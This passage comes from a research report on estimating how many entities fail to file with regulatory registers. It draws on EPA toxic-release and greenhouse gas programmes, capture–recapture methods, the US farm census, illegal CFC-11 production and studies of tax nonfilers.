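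The merged list missed a quarter of known facilities. These had all identified themselves, so the test measures how well the databases capture filers. If the databases captured nonfilers equally well, adding the missing facilities would raise the numbers of filers and nonfilers by a third each and leave coverage unchanged. If nonfilers were harder to find, coverage would be lower still. Since the estimate of 50% was already a maximum, this possibility strengthens the conclusion that most in-scope facilities had probably not filed.

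Asking operators whether the rules applied to them was a poor substitute for checking. About a quarter of those who replied that the rules did not apply were wrong, and more than a third of the facilities contacted never replied. Telephone interviews settled many cases reliably but left a large share undecided. Of the nonresponding facilities that the researchers visited, over a quarter had industrial activities outdoors where rain could reach pollutants, and so probably needed a permit. If that rate applied to all the facilities that did not answer the letter, they would include at least 300 nonfilers. A survey that dropped nonrespondents and accepted every claim of exemption would have missed these nonfilers and the operators who wrongly claimed to be exempt.

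### Leads from other EPA programmes

The EPA holds several overlapping registers, so it can use one to look for facilities missing from another. The most thoroughly documented attempts compare the TRI with the agency's register of chemical accident plans. A facility must file an accident plan if it holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals in a single process. Many plants belong in both registers, so a plant that appears in only one may have failed to file for the other.

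The 4% of apparent TRI nonfilers that proved real came from a search of this kind, among facilities that had filed accident plans but no TRI report. The EPA Office of Inspector General also described three searches in the opposite direction, for TRI filers that should have had an accident plan but did not:

| Search for missing accident plans | Leads | Confirmed nonfilers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's search in four states, 2009 | 39 | 0 |
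| EPA regional office covering Texas and neighbouring states, after the 2009 search | Over 250 | 1 |
| National search, 2016–17, interim results | 563 | 4 |

The interim result is uncertain because five of the ten regional offices were still investigating some of their leads, and a sixth, with 75 leads, had no results available. A draft of the inspector general's report used a better denominator, the 141 leads that four regions had finished investigating. Four of those leads, about 3%, turned out to be nonfilers, and by either measure nearly all the leads were false.

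The EPA office that runs the accident-plan programme explained why in a response printed with the report. Its reasons correspond to different ways a facility can be missing.

| Why a TRI filer seemed to lack an accident plan | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The chemical was too dilute. The accident rules cover hydrochloric acid only at a concentration of 37% or more, for example, while the TRI has a much lower cut-off. | Lawful omission |
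| The TRI form gives the total held across the whole site, but the accident rules apply to each process separately. | Lawful omission |
| The plant had reported acid produced by combustion as though it were stored on site. | Misreporting to the TRI, with no duty to file an accident plan |
| The accident plan listed the chemical as part of a "flammable mixture". | The plant had already filed |

Checking such leads takes far more work than producing them. In the regional search that began with over 250 leads, staff ruled out 172 using information they already had. They wrote to the other 78 facilities, telling each to explain why the rules did not apply or pay a penalty. The office accepted 77 of the explanations, and the one nonfiler was a food-ingredients plant in Arkansas. Duke and Shaver's experience with operators' claims of exemption suggests some caution about the 77. But wrong answers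 were probably less common here, because the EPA had demanded supporting information under threat of a penalty, whereas the stormwater researchers had only asked operators to assess themselves.

Wastewater records were even less useful for finding facilities missing from the TRI. The inspector general's staff downloaded a list of facilities in TRI industries that had wastewater permits but had filed no TRI form. The list didn't give the chemicals or volumes discharged, so the staff couldn't tell which facilities were above the thresholds. They looked into some that discharged large amounts of TRI chemicals, and all of them had filed a TRI form. This is modest evidence that the largest dischargers were not missing, but it covers only water pollution from facilities with permits.

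Yield is the share of leads that turn out to be real nonfilers, so the low yields do not show that nearly every plant files. Suppose 6,000 plants have filed, and a search produces 500 leads, of which 20 are real, a yield of 4%. If those 20 are the only nonfilers, coverage is 99.7%. But if another 3,980 nonfilers are not on the candidate list, coverage is 60% and the yield is still 4%.

The second possibility is serious here because a facility that has filed an accident plan already knows about one EPA reporting duty and has someone who fills in the forms, so it is unusually likely to have filed with the TRI as well. A firm that has never heard of either programme is on neither register and can't become a lead. The accident rules also cover only 140 substances or groups of substances, far fewer than the TRI. A plant whose only TRI chemicals fall outside the accident rules has no reason to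 file an accident plan, whether or not it obeys the TRI rules.

The inspector general's staff found that about 8% of the chemical manufacturing plants they checked, all of which had accident plans, looked like TRI nonfilers. If only 4% of those leads were real, as in the EPA's wider search, then about 0.3% of the plants had broken the law and coverage of this group was close to complete. The 0.3% estimate is rough because it combines two separate searches, and it doesn't apply to plants without accident plans.

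The EPA's chemical safety office told the inspector general that accident plans produced successful leads less often than other sources, such as the National Emissions Inventory, the agency's database of air pollution sources, but it gave no rates. A rate that depends on which list is checked can't measure the TRI's coverage. The 4% is therefore compatible with the 36% of 1991, and the two figures don't show whether nonfiling has become less common since. A comparable modern estimate would need visits to a random sample of facilities, including ones that appear in no EPA database.

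### Greenhouse gas reporting

For greenhouse gases, the usual measure of completeness is the share of national emissions that a programme covers. The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program collects annual reports from three groups, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026). They are facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, suppliers whose fuels or industrial gases would release at least that much if burned or let into the air, and sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. ("Carbon dioxide equivalent" converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)

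Dividing the emissions reported to the programme by the national total shows what share of national emissions the data cover, which is useful for climate policy. But this share does not separate nonfiling from lawful omission, because the national total includes sources that the law exempts. If filers account for 850 of a country's 1,000 million tonnes, the share is 85% whether the other 150 million tonnes come from exempt sources or from nonfilers.

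The same problem affects the EU Emissions Trading System, in which large emitters must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. The share of EU emissions it covers depends mainly on which industries and plant sizes the law includes, so that share is a poor measure of how many operators evade the system.

Suppliers' reports make the share harder to interpret. When a gas company reports the carbon in its gas and a power station reports the emissions from burning that gas, the same tonnes are counted twice. An analyst has to remove the overlap before dividing by the national total. A supplier's sales may help the analyst find a large customer that has not reported, but the analyst can't tell from the supplier's total alone who the buyers were or how much each one burned.

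The national total also depends partly on the reports. According to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, the EPA uses the programme's data to compile its national emissions inventory. Where the inventory relies on those reports, a plant that never filed may be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, which would make the share too high. The article also puts the number of large emitters required to report at about 8,200. If that figure is a count of reports received, as such figures often are, dividing the number of filers by it would give 100% whatever the true rate of nonfiling.

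Estimating the real number would take the same steps as for the TRI, starting with fuel purchases, air permits and industry codes. Screening should be easier for plants that mainly burn fuel, since an investigator can calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the type and amount of fuel. Emissions from chemical processes and leaks depend more on the equipment inside the plant, so facilities with those emissions would need more visits.

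The EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed ending the reporting duty for most types of source. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), 46 source categories would stop reporting after the 2024 reporting year. The remaining category, petroleum and natural gas, is treated differently because Congress required its reporting in 2022. The proposal would drop local gas distribution from that category and suspend the category's other reporting until 2034, the year to which Congress has postponed a charge on the industry's methane emissions.

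The EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later. By July the agency appeared to be planning another postponement, according to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a review by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Many companies had asked the EPA to keep at least part of the programme, partly because they use the data to meet foreign legal requirements and to show that their products have low emissions. Jones's *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (2026) reported that the proposal was still not final on 13 October.

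These changes affect who counts as a nonfiler. A plant that had not reported its 2025 emissions by April 2026 would have been late under the old deadline but had broken no rule under the new one. According to the EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, a 2024 rule added new source categories to the programme, with 2025 as their first reporting year. If the EPA ends reporting after 2024, those sources will have gained and lost a duty to report without ever filing.

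If the EPA adopts the proposal in full, thousands of plants will stop being required to report at once. Nonfiling could fall to almost nothing and coverage by count could reach 100%, even though the register would have lost most of its information about US emissions. The share of national emissions that the register covers would fall immediately.

State programmes would preserve some of the data. New York has adopted its own reporting rule, partly to protect against a federal repeal, and expects the first reports in June 2027. California, Colorado, Oregon and Washington have tied their rules to fixed versions of the federal methods, so a repeal would leave them in place. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities refers to the federal methods without fixing a version and could become obsolete. Beveridge & Diamond sees similar risks in Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota. States that continue could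 use the EPA's past reports as a list of large emitters that may need to report, but the list would become more outdated each year and would omit plants that failed to file with the EPA.

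## Estimating entities that appear on no list

Matching a registry against another list reveals only the nonfilers on that other list. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many entities are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If half the second catch is marked, the biologists probably marked about half the fish in the lake.

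For a registry, appearing on a list takes the place of being caught. Suppose that a register names 120 factories, the fire department knows of 100 factories that should be on the register, and 60 factories are on both lists. The register therefore contains 60% of the factories that the fire department knows about. If it is just as complete for all other factories, then its 120 entries are 60% of the total, and the total is 200. For lists of size n₁ and n₂ with m entities in common:

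**Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200**

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The two lists name 160 different factories: 60 only on the register, 40 only on the fire department's list and 60 on both. An estimated 40 more are on neither. *On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) shows that multiplying the two "only" counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same 40. By count, the register covers 120 of an estimated 200 factories, or 60%.

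The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If lists of 12 and 10 factories have one in common, the estimate is 120, and finding a second match would halve it. With no matches, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction reduces this problem:

**Estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

For the two short lists with one match, Chapman's estimate is about 70 instead of 120. For the lists of 120 and 100, it is 199, so the correction hardly matters. The variance of Chapman's estimate is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ [(m + 1)²(m + 2)], which gives a 95% confidence interval of 177 to 221 for the longer lists. This interval reflects only random variation in which factories appear on each list.

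Chao's lower bound suits a single source that can record the same entity many times, such as a log of public complaints. If n is the number of entities recorded at all, f₁ the number recorded exactly once and f₂ the number recorded exactly twice, then:

**Minimum total = n + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

Suppose complaints name 160 sites, 90 of them once, 45 twice and 25 more often. The formula gives 160 + 8,100 ÷ 90 = 250, so at least 90 sites have probably drawn no complaint. If every site attracted complaints at the same average rate, 250 would be the best estimate of the total. If some sites attract fewer complaints than others, the true total is higher, because those sites are the most likely to have drawn none. *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities* (2011) describes the bound as valid however the rates vary. The bound can still be too high by chance, or if people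 don't complain about a site that someone else has already reported.

The formula must be adjusted for two lists because no entity can appear more than twice. Unadjusted, it would give a "minimum" of 243 for the 160 factories, well above the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 200.

### How the estimate fails

*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind the two-list estimate. The population must not change between the lists, and being on one list must not affect an entity's chance of being on the other. At least one list must be equally likely to include every entity. Neither list may contain duplicates or out-of-scope entries, and the analyst must match the lists perfectly. The table shows what happens to the example when an assumption fails but the lists still have 120 and 100 entries.

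| What goes wrong | Overlap | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| The analyst misses 10 true matches | 50 | 240 | 200 |
| The analyst makes 10 false matches | 70 | 171 | 200 |
| The lists draw on the same sources | 80 | 150 | 200 |
| Both lists favour large factories | 78 | 154 | 200 |
| A fifth of factories close and new ones replace them | 48 | 250 | 200 |
| 20 factories found only on the second list are exempt | 60 | 200 | 160 |
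| 50 more factories could never appear on either list | 60 | 200 | 250 |

Missed matches raise the estimate in two ways. The analyst counts ten factories twice, so the lists appear to contain 170 factories instead of 160. The smaller overlap also makes both lists look less complete, so the estimated number of factories on neither list rises from 40 to 70. Advani and colleagues' algorithm missed about 3% of true matches, which would inflate a capture–recapture estimate by a similar proportion. Lists with worse name and address data could inflate it much more.

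Shared sources instead make the estimate too low. If the registry's staff had used the fire department's list to find factories, 80 might be on both lists. The lists would then name 140 different factories and miss 60 of the 200, but the estimate would be that they missed only 10. According to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017), this kind of dependence is common in public health and demography. It is probably common among firms too, as with the plants that file both accident plans and TRI reports. Dependence can also raise the estimate. If registering with one agency excused a factory from registering with the other, the overlap might fall to 40, and the estimated total would be 300.

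*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied Chapman's formula to two automated searches of 2,000 prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. A keyword search flagged 49 markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common, which gives an estimate of 91. Markets that one search could find were probably easier for the other to find too, so the study uses the estimate to diagnose what the searches miss rather than as a total.

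Differences between factories can bias the estimate even if the lists have no connection. Suppose 100 factories are large and 100 are small. The register contains 90 of the large ones and 30 of the small ones, while the fire department's list contains 80 and 20. By chance, 72 large factories and 6 small ones would be on both lists, and the estimate would be 154 instead of 200. Estimating each group separately corrects this, since 90 × 80 ÷ 72 gives 100 large factories and 30 × 20 ÷ 6 gives 100 small ones. But an analyst can only do this for characteristics that both lists record.

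These differences do not bias the estimate if one of the lists is a random sample. If the fire department had inspected a random half of all factories, its list would contain about 50 large and 50 small ones. About 45 of the large ones and 15 of the small ones would also be on the register. The overlap would therefore be about 60 and the estimate about 200, which is the correct total even though the register favours large factories.

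An analyst with only two lists cannot test whether they are independent, because estimating the total and the completeness of each list uses all three available counts (entities only on the first, only on the second, and on both). A third list raises the number of counts to seven, which is enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is related, but the analyst must still assume that no further dependence links all three.

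### When the missing are hiding

The last row of the table matters most for enforcement. If 50 factories have no permits, pay no local taxes and never let in an inspector, they don't change any of the counts, so the register's estimated coverage would still be 60%, while its true coverage would be 120 out of 250, or 48%. Adding more official lists wouldn't help if the same factories avoided those too. Capture–recapture covers only entities with some chance of being listed, which *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) calls the observable population.

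Treating the estimate as a minimum is therefore usually sensible, but hiding can also push the estimate up. A firm that hides by giving each agency a different name looks like several firms, because its records are not matched. Exempt and outdated entries also inflate the estimate, so an analyst should screen them out before calling the result a minimum.

A better remedy is a second list that entities can't avoid through their own behaviour. For businesses that occupy land, investigators can make such a list by choosing places at random and recording the businesses there.

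### The US Census of Agriculture

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses this approach to count nearly two million farms. Its statistics agency, NASS, runs a farm census every five years, most recently for 2022. A farm is any place that sold, or normally would have sold, at least $1,000 of agricultural products that year. According to NASS's *Census of Agriculture Methodology*, the agency builds its mailing list from sources such as government records, producer associations and lists of pesticide applicators. The 2022 list had about 2.9 million records. Of these, 800,000 were only potential farms, and many real farms were not on the list. The response rate was 61%, down from 71.8% in 2017.

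The second list comes from the June Area Survey. Benecha, Sartore and colleagues explain in *Extending the Dual-system Estimation for the Census of Agriculture* that NASS divides up all US land outside Alaska and samples segments of about a square mile. Staff record every operation in each sampled segment. Some kinds of land are more likely to be sampled, but NASS knows the probabilities and can correct for them. In 2022 it sampled 14,015 segments, checked the operators' names against the mailing list, and confirmed 1,913 farms that were not on it.

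The census counts a farm directly only if the farm is on the mailing list, someone responds, and NASS classifies it as a farm from the answers. NASS estimates the probability of each step with a model based on the farm's characteristics. In an invented example, farms of a certain kind have an 80% chance of being on the list, a 75% chance of responding if listed, and a 90% chance of being classified correctly if they respond, so their chance of being counted is 54%. Some places that NASS counts as farms are not farms, so suppose that 95% of those in this group are genuine. Each place counted as a farm in the group then receives a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.76. NASS adds up the weights to estimate the number of farms. To estimate total land or sales, it multiplies each farm's acreage or sales by its weight and adds up the results.

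The table shows how much of each final 2022 estimate came from these adjustments.

| | Farms | Land in farms | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final estimate** | **1,900,487** | **880 million acres** | **$543 billion** |
| Missing from the mailing list | 15.7% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Did not respond | 15.4% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Misclassified (net) | 13.4% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| **Total adjustment** | **44.5%** | **27.7%** | **22.7%** |

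NASS counted only a little over half of US farms directly. Its mailing list covered about 84% of farms but 97% of farmland, because the missing farms were mostly small. The list lacked 29.7% of farms under 10 acres but only 1.9% of those with 2,000 acres or more. NASS also followed up about 126,000 large or unusual operations individually until it had accounted for every one.

The three adjustments correspond to different problems in a registry. A farm missing from the mailing list is like a nonfiler unknown to the agency, and a farm that did not respond is like a nonfiler whose address the agency has. A farm that NASS misclassified as a nonfarm is like an entity that an agency wrongly accepts as exempt. Misclassification accounts for nearly five times as much land as gaps in the list, so rechecking supposed nonfarms would recover far more farmland than searching for unlisted farms.

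Older totals are not directly comparable with the 2022 total of 44.5%. The adjustment for the 2007 census was about 30% of farms, according to a presentation from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2014), but it covered only nonresponse and gaps in the list. Those two items come to 31% for 2022, so most of the apparent increase comes from adding misclassification.

The standard error for the 2022 farm count is 36,680, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.83 million to 1.97 million. The 2007 census reported a standard error of 4,775, although it too had estimated hundreds of thousands of farms indirectly. Standard errors depend heavily on which uncertainties the statisticians include. Even the 2022 figure assumes that the mailing list and the area survey are independent once the model has allowed for differences between farms. NASS carefully keeps the two separate,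 which makes independence more plausible than it would be for two lists of permits.

Benecha, Abreu and colleagues report in *Evaluation of a New Approach for Estimating the Number of U.S. Farms* that the area survey's farm counts can also be biased, mainly because staff misclassify pieces of land. Benecha, Sartore and colleagues tested a version of the census model on simulated farms and recovered totals close to the true ones. However, they generated the data to fit the model's assumptions and left out misclassification, so the test shows that the calculation works when the assumptions hold but doesn't show whether real farms satisfy them.

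NASS also caps each farm's weight at six to avoid implausible county totals. This cap could undercount the types of farm that are hardest to find. If the census captured only one in ten farms of some type, each would need a weight of ten, so the cap could leave out up to 40% of the farms of that type.

Random land sampling is much less efficient for rare facilities. The 14,015 segments cover roughly half a percent of US land outside Alaska. If a country had 200 hidden factories scattered at random, a sample of that share would contain one on average. Investigators could sample industrial zones more heavily, but they would still need to visit some places outside them, or factories there would have no chance of appearing in the sample.

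As a further check, NASS adjusts the weights to keep its totals for major commodities close to outside figures, such as the amount of cotton ginned or the number of animals slaughtered. If the farms in the census seemed to grow much less cotton than the gins had processed, NASS would know that some cotton was missing, even without finding the farms that grew it.

### Unreported CFC-11

Atmospheric scientists used a total from outside the reporting system to detect illegal production of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once widely used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked CFC-11, but those emissions should have declined as the remaining stock shrank.

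Scientists can estimate global emissions without anyone's report, because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and breaks down slowly:

**Emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the atmosphere**

The second term is negative when the total in the atmosphere is falling. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from about 54,000 in that period to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

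The increase did not by itself prove that anyone was making CFC-11, so the researchers considered other explanations:

- **Changes in the atmosphere.** Shifts in air circulation could have slowed the gas's destruction. Computer models suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it. The concentration gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and in the models this happened only if emissions rose.
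- **Old foam and equipment.** To explain the emissions, the share of the old stock escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. Demolishing buildings releases CFC-11, but that should have happened first in the developed countries that used most of it in the 1970s, and US emissions were falling.
- **Accidental production.** Factories can create some CFC-11 while making other chemicals, but the researchers expected the amount to be small and most factories to capture it.

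The most likely remaining explanation was new, unreported production. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. After 2012, samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of other industrial gases from that region, and weather data showed that the air had passed over the region.

In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements taken closer to the source to attribute at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, identifies Hebei and Shandong as the main provinces in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. EIA's own investigation in 2018 had found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers, providing evidence about particular businesses that air samples could not. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*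 reports that evidence emerged against 18 companies that year. The Chinese environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties.

Factory inspections in China found some banned substances, but in far smaller amounts than the atmospheric data implied, according to idw, a German science news service. The authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, then found that emissions had fallen by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average for 2008–2012. The drop came before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers thought stronger enforcement was probably the cause. The new figures also supported the original finding, because the increase in emissions was still about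 13,000 tonnes after the researchers corrected for air circulation.

The inspections don't show how much of the production they ended directly, because some producers may have stopped before inspectors arrived and others may have escaped detection. Some of the production may also have taken place outside eastern China. The region accounted for 60 ± 30% of the later fall in emissions, which suggests that other places contributed, but nobody had identified where the rest of the original increase came from.

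The unreported quantity is also much less certain than total emissions, which the scientists knew to within about 15%. Emissions should have been falling as the CFC-11 in old foam ran out, so the illegal excess was larger than the 13,000-tonne increase. Montzka and colleagues put it at 17,000–37,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018, depending on how fast old foam leaks. Most newly made CFC-11 stays inside the foam for years, so production must have been larger still. They estimated it at 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year, a fourfold range. The new foam will keep leaking after production stops, which makes it harder to tell past violations from current ones.

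The atmospheric total, like a national emissions total, doesn't by itself separate misreporting, nonfiling and lawful omission. For CFC-11, leakage from old foam was the main lawful part. Whether unreported production counts as misreporting or nonfiling depends on who has to file. Governments report national production under the Montreal Protocol, so a government that reported almost none while illegal factories operated had misreported, even if it didn't know about them. If those factories also had to report to national authorities and never did, they were nonfilers at that level. The atmospheric measurements would be the same if a registered factory had made the gas and left it out of its report.

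CFC-11 was also an unusually favourable case. Legal production had almost ended, so new production stood out, and the emissions entered a shared atmosphere that scientists could sample. Even so, the uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes in the original estimate could have hidden a small illegal producer. An analyst comparing AI chip sales with declared chips would have the same difficulty identifying the holders, and would have no equivalent of atmospheric sampling to detect the missing chips.

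## Why some entities do not file and others file falsely

A plant may be missing from the TRI because nobody there has heard of it, or because its owner knows the law and does not want to publish the figures. The difference matters for enforcement, since a letter explaining the law may get an uninformed owner to file but is unlikely to persuade one who is deliberately evading it. It also affects how much the missing plants are likely to emit, because ignorance should be most common in small firms without specialist staff, while firms with the most to hide gain the most from evasion.

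### Nonfilers in Minnesota

Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, tried to separate the two explanations using data on Minnesota facilities and the TRI in 1991. Simply comparing violators with other facilities could mislead, because the authorities knew only about the violators they had caught. If inspectors mostly visit large plants, most known violators will be large, even if small plants break the law more often.

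Brehm and Hamilton therefore used detection-controlled estimation, a statistical method that treats a violation and its detection as separate events and estimates both together. They added a third event, which is whether the law covers the facility at all. Applied to a register like the TRI, the method works roughly like this:

1. Give each facility a probability C that the law covers it, based on characteristics such as its industry and number of employees.
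2. Give it a probability V that it fails to file if the law covers it, based on signs of ignorance and signs of a motive to evade.
3. Give it a probability D that the agency catches it if it fails to file, based on whatever affects inspections.
4. Multiply these to get the probability of each outcome that the agency can observe.
5. Find the weights for all the characteristics that make the observed outcomes most probable.

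The table shows step 4 for two invented sets of facilities, assuming that exempt facilities never file and that inspectors never accuse anyone wrongly.

| What the agency observes | Probability | C = 50%, V = 30%, D = 20% | C = 40%, V = 12.5%, D = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report | C × (1 − V) | 35% | 35% |
| A nonfiler it has caught | C × V × D | 3% | 3% |
| Neither | (1 − C) + C × V × (1 − D) | 62% | 62% |

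Widespread nonfiling with poor detection produces the same observed outcomes as rare nonfiling with good detection, even though coverage by count is 70% in the first case and 87.5% in the second. To distinguish them, the analyst needs characteristics that affect only one stage. For example, regular visits by another agency might make a nonfiler easier to catch without changing whether the law covers it.

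Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used differences between examiners in IRS audits from 1982 and 1985 to estimate how much evasion they missed, and concluded that the average examiner detected about half of all evasion. His estimate of the 1987 tax gap, $83.7 billion, was very close to the $84.9 billion that the IRS had reached by a different method. But his model also implied that examiners were slightly worse at spotting overstated deductions than unreported income, which is odd because deductions leave a paper trail. He warned that such models estimate absolute levels less reliably than the relative effects of different characteristics, and suggested giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases to help establish the absolute level.

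This problem affects Brehm and Hamilton's main finding less than it would affect a nonfiling rate, because the finding concerns relative effects. Characteristics linked to ignorance explained violations better than characteristics linked to evasion. Violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals.

*Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs* (Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006) describes evidence that firms with the largest sales were less likely to fail to report. Brehm and Hamilton attributed this to these firms being more likely to employ dedicated environmental staff. Subsidiaries of larger companies were also less likely to fail to report, perhaps because the parent company supplied environmental and legal staff who knew the rules.

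Evans and colleagues object that a parent company's staff also make it easier to comply. A subsidiary that can hand the form to a specialist at head office has less reason to skip it, even if its managers already knew about the law. The same objection applies to large firms with their own specialists. Brehm and Hamilton's finding that the smallest generators of hazardous waste were less likely to violate the law also suggests that the effort of complying mattered. They explained that these facilities had less work to do to comply.

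The Minnesota data are therefore better evidence of who the nonfilers were than of what they knew. A small firm without an environmental department might never have heard of the TRI, or might have decided that the form wasn't worth the trouble. In either case, the typical nonfiler was not a large polluter hiding its emissions. If the same was true elsewhere, the third or more of facilities that GAO thought were missing nationally for 1988 probably accounted for a much smaller share of emissions. The method could still miss a few large evaders, because it has little data to work from if the authorities have never caught anyone like them.

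### Reminders and threats

An experiment can distinguish ignorance from evasion more directly than a comparison of firms can. If people don't comply because they don't know or have forgotten the rules, a plain reminder should work about as well as a threat. If they are evading, a credible threat should work better.

*Active Ghosts* (Mascagni, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Rwanda on taxpayers who had filed returns with zero in every field. Such returns made up more than half of all corporate income tax returns. The researchers randomly assigned about 9,800 of these taxpayers to receive no message or one of three texts: a reminder of the deadline, a warning about fines for underreporting, or a note that leaving the tax register could take only three days.

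Of those who received no message and then filed, 86.4% reported zero again. The reminder lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, the warning of a fine by 2.0 and the note about leaving by 2.3. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the warning had no visible advantage over the reminder. This is only weak evidence against evasion as a reason for reporting zero, since a threat works only on people who believe it. The note about leaving also raised the share who left the register from 1% to about 2%.

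Most of the zero returns were probably true. In telephone interviews with 30 of these taxpayers, 73% said they had registered a business that never operated. Tax authority staff made the calls, so an evader would have had good reason to give the same answer. But tax officials also described door-to-door registration campaigns that paid little attention to whether people had any income. These campaigns added many filers with little or no income to the register. New registrations rose by 66% in 2014, and the share of zero returns increased sharply at around the same time.

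### False filings

Someone who files a false return knows that the registry exists, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for misreporting than for nonfiling, although a filer may still misunderstand a detailed rule. The University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* describes Romi's study of whether companies made legally required disclosures of sanctions that the EPA imposed on them between 1996 and 2006. Disclosure depended on the size of the penalty, the company's environmental record, whether it belonged to an environmentally sensitive industry, and whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened corporate reporting, had taken effect. This suggests that companies responded to incentives, although a large penalty or a new law may also have made their lawyers more aware of the rules.

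A company can also file false figures without its owner intending to, so an inspector who asks only whether the company had a motive to lie would miss some cases. Evans and colleagues consider a firm whose owner wants to comply but relies on figures from division managers competing for promotion. A manager who spends less on controlling pollution and hides the extra emissions appears more productive. Suppose three managers are competing and cheating raises a manager's chance of winning from one in three to one in two. If the only penalty is losing the promotion, their model implies that the owner must check at least a third of the time to be sure of deterring everyone. If a manager caught cheating also loses something worth half as much as the promotion, checking a sixth of the time is enough.

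### Ghosts

Economists call taxpayers who file nothing "ghosts". Erard and Ho (1999), in *Searching for Ghosts*, asked when someone who is willing to break the law would rather be a ghost than file a false return. They compared the expected value of the two options:

**Filing: (1 − p) × U[Y − tX − c] + p × U[Y − tX − (1 + θ)t(Y − X) − c]**

**Not filing: (1 − q) × U[Y − W] + q × U[Y − W − (1 + f)(tY − W)]**

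Y is the person's true income, X the income reported, t the tax rate, W the tax paid in advance and c the cost of completing the return. For a filer, the chance of discovery is p and the penalty rate on unpaid tax is θ. For a nonfiler, they are q and f. U is the value the person places on the money left over, which allows for dislike of risk.

Suppose someone owes 20,000 in tax on an income of 100,000 but is willing to pay only 12,000. She can file a return showing an income of 60,000, or pay 12,000 in advance and file nothing. In both cases she keeps 88,000 if she escapes detection and owes the other 8,000 plus a penalty if she doesn't. If the chances of detection and the penalties are equal, and completing the form takes no time or money, she has no reason to prefer one option over the other. Nonfiling becomes more attractive if returns are harder to complete, if the authority audits filers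 more often or punishes false returns more heavily, or if it rarely looks for nonfilers.

Erard and Ho tested this with unusually good data. The IRS sampled about 23,000 people from the 83 million for whom it had no 1988 return, most of whom had no duty to file. Agents located about 80% of the sample, but the people they found represented only 57% of the 83 million, because each sampled person in the hard-to-find groups stood for more of the population. The agents identified 4,563 true nonfilers and obtained returns from 3,549 of them. Examiners audited 2,195 of those returns line by line.

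From these cases, Erard and Ho estimated that ghosts had failed to file 7.9 million returns. Beyond what they had already paid, ghosts owed about $5 billion in income tax and $2.8 billion in self-employment tax. The IRS, which made an allowance for income that examiners miss, put their unpaid income tax at $11 billion, compared with $73 billion for people who filed. Misreporting was therefore a much larger problem than nonfiling, as in the 2022 tax gap. Filers' average income was more than two and a half times that of ghosts.

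Nonfiling was especially common among people with business income, labourers, mechanics, service station workers and insurance agents. Many of these people have income that the tax authority can't easily see. Lawyers and government officials were somewhat less likely to file than executives and accountants, which is hard to explain by ignorance of the filing requirement.

People whom agents could locate more easily were also more likely to file, as the model predicts for people who weigh the risk of discovery. But people who are easy to find may also receive more reminders, so some of the others may not have known that they had to file. Among people with incomes close to the filing threshold, each extra hour needed to complete the return raised the probability of not filing by about two percentage points. Those who didn't file may have decided that the return wasn't worth the effort, or assumed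 that they were below the threshold.

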